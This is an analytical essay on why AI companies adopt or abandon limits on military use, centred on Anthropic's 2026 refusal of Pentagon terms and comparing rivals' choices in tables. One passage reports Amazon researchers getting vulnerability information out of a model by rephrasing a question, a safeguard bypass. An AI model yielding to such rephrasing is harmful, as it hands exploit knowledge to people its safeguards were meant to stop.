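No single explanation fits every company. By autumn 2026, the maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract was about a day of the company's revenue, so losing that money probably didn't make refusing hard. The government could do much more damage through Anthropic's other customers and its suppliers. Staff and customers influenced some of the companies' promises, but had less influence over whether the companies kept them. Anthropic's refusal is hard to explain unless its leaders believed at least some of what they said.

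### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ on when a company should speak, what it should promise and when it should give way.

| Explanation | When the company speaks | What it promises | When it gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market competition | When customers, recruits or investors are comparing it with rivals | Something that sets it apart at a low price | When a rival gains by promising less |
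| Scaling costs | When it is raising money or courting a large customer | Few limits that a large customer would mind | When its bills grow faster than its income |
| Pressure from the state | After officials make a demand, an offer or a threat | Terms close to what officials want | When officials threaten something it cannot afford to lose |
| Pressure from staff | After a protest or resignations | Limits on the work that staff dislike | When staff lose bargaining power |
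| Conviction | Before anyone asks, and in private as well as in public | Limits that cost it business | When its leaders change, or the facts behind their reasons do |

These predictions overlap, since an executive may adopt a limit out of conviction, because it helps with hiring, or for both reasons. The most useful cases for telling them apart are therefore those in which a company's beliefs conflicted with its interests.

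### Are military contracts large enough to matter?

A company that trains leading models has to pay for computing power long before customers pay to use them. If sales don't cover the cost, it raises money from investors or signs long contracts with cloud suppliers, who expect it to keep growing. Signing large customers is the quickest way to show growth, and few customers are larger than the Pentagon. On this account, a company that starts with firm limits will relax them as its models cost more to train, even if nobody there has changed their mind about ethics.

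Anthropic's costs are enormous. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* reports that the company spends almost all of its revenue on research and development, compared with up to 15% at Google. In late September, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) described costs of $518 billion. Five weeks later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) put the company's spending commitments at nearly $900 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same things. Anthropic has committed at least $269 billion to computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026).

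Anthropic's Pentagon contract was very small beside these sums, with a ceiling of $200 million over two years. That ceiling equals about 4% of the company's 2025 revenue, which PYMNTS gives as nearly $4.6 billion, and would have covered about 0.02% of Anthropic's spending commitments. In the third quarter of 2026 the company took in $17 billion, or roughly $185 million a day.

Anthropic was smaller when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February, so the autumn figures make the choice look easier than it was. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. About $11.5 billion of that seems to have come in the second quarter, which leaves $4.8 billion for the first quarter. At the first-quarter rate, the contract was worth less than four days' revenue. Amodei may not have foreseen how fast the company would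 grow, but he had just raised $30 billion and did not need the Pentagon's money to cover immediate expenses.

The scaling explanation is stronger if the $200 million was only a start. That is plausible, because the 2025 contracts were for prototypes, and a company that builds a successful prototype can expect more work. The Next Web estimates the market for classified AI at tens of billions of dollars, which would matter even to Anthropic. But the explanation would also lead us to expect that the company with the greater need for money would be more likely to accept the Pentagon's term. Anthropic, which spends nearly everything it earns on research, refused it, while Google, which could have given up the work with much less strain, accepted it.

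### The state's power over other customers

Scaling costs matter more indirectly, because they make a company dependent on a few suppliers that also work for the government. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic its computing power, resell its models and do business with the military. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

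On 27 February, Hegseth ordered military contractors to end any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Pentagon's business was worth a few days of Anthropic's revenue, but the order threatened the whole company. If Hegseth had been able to enforce it literally, Amazon would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Anthropic might have lost the machines that run Claude.

Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal power to do this, and on 5 March Amodei told customers that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. Many were alarmed anyway, and Anthropic told the court that it stood to lose billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic had reason to estimate high when asking a judge for help, but even the low end of "billions" is ten times the value of the contract.

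In June the U.S. government showed that it could disrupt access for all of Anthropic's customers. On 12 June it barred every foreign national from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, the company switched both models off for everyone, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

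Reports that the government had restricted access to the new models were therefore correct, but whether officials were punishing Anthropic for its red lines is much less clear. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, relays media reports that the trigger was instead a finding by Amazon researchers, who could get information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable 5 by rephrasing a question. Amazon took this finding to the White House and, according to some reports, had told Anthropic first.

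Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models would reveal the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives supported it in a letter, calling the ability normal for any model built to write secure code. Their criticism makes the order look excessive, but officials could still have issued it in good faith. Hegseth celebrated, posting that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have removed Anthropic, but he runs a different department. There are also no reports that Anthropic had to soften its red lines to get the order lifted.

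Amazon had invested some $8 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $25 billion more, but it also sells competing models. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". A company that relies on such an investor cannot count on that investor's support in a dispute with the government.

The state's power over a company's other customers was thus a much stronger pressure than the contract money, but it has two problems as an explanation of what companies did. Anthropic faced the worst of this pressure and did not give way. Fear of the same treatment also can't have been the main reason its rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms, because they did so before anyone knew how the government would respond to a refusal. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*,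 officials say that Google, OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work too. Fear could have played a larger part in Google's classified agreement, which it signed two months after the government had made an example of Anthropic.

### Staff inside and outside the company

Google's record suggests that staff can win a commitment more easily than they can preserve one. Protesting employees got a weapons pledge from the company in 2018, when the contract at issue was small, but could not stop the classified agreement in 2026.

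In March 2026 Jeff Dean and other Google employees signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, even though Anthropic competes directly with Google. They would have had no reason to do this if they cared only about Google's success. Their support may have encouraged Anthropic, but it did not stop Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms a few weeks later.

Staff might have more influence through recruitment than through protest, because unfilled jobs are harder for a company to ignore than a petition. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Amodei's stance won support from his employees and suggests that it could help the company recruit "idealistic engineers". That is a reasonable guess, but no published hiring figures are available to test it.

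An older case shows how military work can hurt a small employer. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, quotes an executive whose start-up had won a research award from the Pentagon. Twelve job candidates withdrew when they heard about it, and the award also made it harder to raise money from venture investors. The start-up closed in December 2019, though the executive does not say the award caused this. At another firm, several employees refused to work on defence projects, and some objected to the firm doing such work at all.

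The same work attracts other engineers. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) takes both phrases in its title from AI professionals' answers to questions about Pentagon contracts. One respondent gave "cool projects" as the most convincing reason to do the work, and another gave the "war machine" as the most convincing reason not to.

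This division among engineers helps explain why companies publish opposite values. Anthropic can recruit people who want limits, while Palantir recruits people who think Silicon Valley owes the military its help. If staff pressure shapes published values, companies should sort themselves by their values, and a company should find it hardest to change position once it has hired people who agree with it. Google, which hired for neither position, had staff on both sides and could risk disappointing some of them.

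### Customers and investors

Consumers briefly responded to Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's signing by downloading Claude and deleting ChatGPT. This boycott may well have influenced OpenAI. Within three days of announcing its agreement, the company had negotiated tighter wording on surveillance, the subject most likely to worry an ordinary American user, but left the weapons clause unchanged.

The boycott explains less about Anthropic's decision. It came afterwards, so it could have been a motive only if Amodei expected it. Anthropic also sells mainly to businesses, and the Milwaukee Sun attributes the company's 2026 growth largely to Claude Code, a programming tool. The dispute alarmed many of Anthropic's business customers, so an executive thinking only of them would have had good reason to settle.

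Those customers mostly stayed. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that Anthropic's revenue was running at an annual rate of $81 billion by November, and that the company warned growth may slow sharply. The figures show that a company can refuse the Pentagon and still prosper if its product is good enough, but not that customers were paying for its principles.

The evidence on investors is similar. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, reportedly abandoned an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of the Pentagon dispute. That was small compared with the $30 billion Anthropic raised in February. The dispute may not have been the only reason, since Anthropic had also opposed the White House over state AI laws and chip exports to China.

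Anthropic approached 1789 Capital while it was trying to improve its relations with the administration. It had also put a former Trump official on its board and spent $3.1 million on lobbying. It was evidently willing to seek goodwill in other ways, as long as it could keep its two limits.

The planned stock market listing was a larger test. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially to go public. The export order followed eleven days later, and Roytburg asked whether investors had allowed for a government that could switch off the company's main product overnight. In September the company lost its case in the D.C. Circuit. Yet in November it priced its shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, valuing the company at more than $1.4 trillion. Investors evidently did not think the blacklisting would cripple the business. But Google, Microsoft, Nvidia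 and the chipmaker AMD had together agreed to buy $26 billion of the shares, and all four have commercial reasons to want Anthropic to keep growing.

A stock market listing may put more pressure on commitments in future. Straight Arrow News points out that if OpenAI released a better model while Anthropic was holding one back, analysts might call Anthropic slow and "too safe". The only evidence so far points the other way, since Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed a model on 30 November. Its main rivals will face the same test. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, and OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing that it expects in 2027.

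### What other AI firms think of military work

The companies in the news are a few very large ones, but Andrew Bowne, a Pentagon lawyer writing a doctoral thesis, surveyed a wider group. He invited 370 American AI firms whose products might have a defence use, and 111 completed the survey, most of them small. He then interviewed leaders at 15 of them.

Nearly 65% of the firms were comfortable with the Pentagon using their product for lethal purposes, 11% were not, and the rest were neutral. About three-quarters trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically. When Bowne asked what put them off working with it, 68% chose the length of the contracting process, 60% its complexity, and only 8% ethical concerns. In a separate question, 24% gave ethical reasons *for* working with the Pentagon, about three times the share put off by ethical concerns.

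More than half of the firms would refuse a contract that gave the government unlimited rights in their software, while 9% would refuse one because the product might end up in a weapon. None of the 15 leaders described military use as an absolute obstacle, though several set limits on it. One, from a large company, compared general-purpose AI to cars and said the company would probably hesitate if the Pentagon started asking for tanks. Others had a concern that was both ethical and commercial, that customers would avoid them if their AI helped to kill people.

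If these answers are typical, most AI firms are already willing to accept military work without pressure from the state or investors, and they stay silent about limits because they have few. Google's 2018 pledge and Anthropic's refusal would then be exceptions that need explaining, such as by an unusual workforce or unusual leaders.

The survey results call for caution because the firms volunteered, and those that disliked the military had less reason to answer 73 questions about selling to it. Bowne also told them that he worked for the Pentagon, which may have made some of them more polite. The survey is also old. *Making the Pentagon an Even More Attractive Customer for AI Upstarts* already presented the results as new, and *Industry Perspectives on Contracting With the Defense Department* dates that article to February 2021, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and five years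 before the Pentagon demanded "all lawful purposes".

Most importantly, Bowne asked about lethal use in general, not about fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. Anthropic lets the military use Claude to plan operations, so it might well have said it was comfortable with lethal use too. Bowne cites another survey in which technologists were significantly more comfortable with military AI under a soldier's supervision than with fully autonomous systems. His results are good evidence against the idea that AI firms are generally pacifist, but they don't show that most would have accepted the uses Anthropic refused.

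### The charge of ethics washing

Critics of corporate principles often call them ethics washing, meaning that a company publishes them to ward off regulation or criticism rather than to change what it does. If the critics are right, the principles should appear soon after a scandal, be vague, give no outsider the power to enforce them, and disappear once they become expensive.

Google's 2018 principles fit this description quite closely. OpenAI's red lines partly fit it, because the company's summary of them is much stricter than the contract. The 2023 White House commitments also fit it well, since companies got credit for signing and faced no penalty for breaking them.

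Companies also gain from defining the terms by which others judge them. Each leading AI company has its own definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) call these definitions "political instruments" that legitimise a company's business model and influence what proof regulators and investors ask for. The same could be said of "mass surveillance" or "human control". A company that defines these terms itself can make commitments about them without changing much of what it does.

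David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made almost the opposite accusation in October 2025, charging Anthropic with "fear-mongering" and "regulatory capture", which means getting the government to write rules that suit one company. Anthropic was promoting an AI safety bill in California while the White House was trying to override state laws. Large companies do sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, so the suspicion is not absurd. But it does little to explain the red lines. The law Amodei wanted on the bulk purchase of Americans' data would restrict the government without holding back OpenAI or Google.

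The main problem with ethics washing as a general explanation is that some companies lost business over their principles. Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract, and Anthropic lost its place in the military's systems. A determined critic can say that the losses were themselves good publicity, but by that standard any conduct would count as ethics washing, and we could learn nothing about a particular company from the charge.

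Insincere principles can also have real effects. Google's staff spent years holding the company to principles that its management may never have much liked. So a company that only wants to appear ethical takes some risk by writing anything specific.

### The case for conviction

The best evidence for conviction is how Anthropic acted in private. Its usage policy for the military contained the two limits before the dispute began. Amodei then defended them for weeks in private emails to Emil Michael, which the public saw only because of a lawsuit. Someone who wanted the limits mainly for publicity could have traded them away quietly, as Anthropic did with most of its other restrictions. Amodei also justified the limits in private much as he did in public, by arguing that the law permits surveillance he considers dangerous.

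He then refused, even though the threat to his other customers had already been made. Scaling costs and state pressure both predict that he would have signed. Staff support and consumer approval may have made refusing easier, but risking the company on them would have been reckless.

Amodei may not have thought he was risking the company. Anthropic believed the law confined a designation to Pentagon contracts, and Claude was the only leading model in use on classified systems, so he might have expected Hegseth to back down or a court to stop him. In that case the refusal is evidence of a weaker conviction, since he would have thought he was risking less. It is also hard to learn much from the months that followed. After refusing so publicly, Anthropic would have lost the trust of its staff and customers if it had given in, so even an insincere company might have held out.

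Conviction is also a weak explanation because it can fit almost anything. In the same week Anthropic kept its red lines, it dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Its leaders could sincerely defend both decisions because they believe the world is safer with Anthropic at the front of the field. Amodei has also compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He probably means it, and he annoyed the White House by saying it, but a ban would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

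Karp's beliefs are even harder to test, because he has argued for AI weapons for years while running a company that profits from them. He appears sincere, but nobody has yet offered Palantir a large sum to abandon its principles, so there is no way to tell whether it would accept.

Individual employees provide clearer evidence of conviction than companies do. Alex Turner left Google without another job lined up, which is hard to explain as marketing. But an employee who resigns decides only for themselves, while a chief executive has to weigh their convictions against the interests of investors, customers and thousands of staff.

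### The cases side by side

The last two columns of the table are judgments about the balance of evidence, and some of them are close.

| Case | Prompt | Cost to the company | Pressure | Outcome | Supports | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearpath's refusal, 2014 | A founder's initiative | Possible sales; no known contract | Little that outsiders can see | Same position for at least eight years | Conviction | Staff and state pressure |
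| Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | Staff protest over Project Maven | Maven and a $10 billion bid | A growing military market | Google withdrew it in 2025 | Staff pressure at first, market competition later | Conviction among managers |
| Researchers' joint pledge, 2018 | Fear of an arms race | Nothing for most signatories | Pentagon demands on a few, years later | No enforcement; Musk joined a Pentagon weapons study | Conviction in some individuals | Conviction in others |
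| Helsing's choice of democracies, from 2021 | The company's founding purpose | Unknown; it names no customer it has refused | Demand for weapons in Europe | It still has the policy | Conviction or recruitment | Nothing clearly |
| Robot makers' pledge, 2022 | Videos of home-made armed robots | Little for makers with civilian customers | Cheap robots and resale | Boston Dynamics kept its ban; armies armed Unitree's robots | Market competition | Staff pressure |
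| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Its own initiative, in the hope that rivals would follow | Stricter safeguards | Rivals that might not pause | Anthropic withdrew it in 2026 | Market competition | Conviction, if that means keeping a rule whatever rivals do |
| OpenAI's removal of its military ban, 2024 | Defence work that the ban might have covered | Some criticism | Demand from the military | More defence contracts | Market competition | Conviction behind the ban |
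| Anthropic's red lines, 2026 | The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful purposes" | A contract worth up to $200 million, and billions more at risk | Federal ban, designation and threats to its customers | Anthropic kept them; the military dropped Claude | Conviction, helped by staff support | Scaling costs and state pressure |
| OpenAI's red lines, 2026 | A Pentagon deal, hours after Anthropic's punishment | Lost users and a senior resignation | Consumers, critics and the Pentagon | Tighter surveillance wording; weapons clause unchanged | Market competition, including customer pressure | Conviction strong enough to refuse a contract |
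| Google's classified agreement, 2026 | The Pentagon's "any lawful use" order | Resignations and a union drive | Letter from more than 600 staff | Google kept the agreement | Market competition, perhaps state pressure | Staff pressure |
| Palantir's 22 points, 2026 | A book's anniversary, perhaps also Anthropic's punishment | Some goodwill in Europe | Criticism of its immigration work | Palantir published more points in June | Market competition and conviction | Nothing clearly, since belief and profit agree |
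| Anduril's rule of selling wherever the US government allows | Its founders' view that elected leaders should decide | Criticism of its Emirati partnership | Demand from allied governments | Anduril kept the rule | Market competition and conviction | Nothing clearly, since belief and profit agree |
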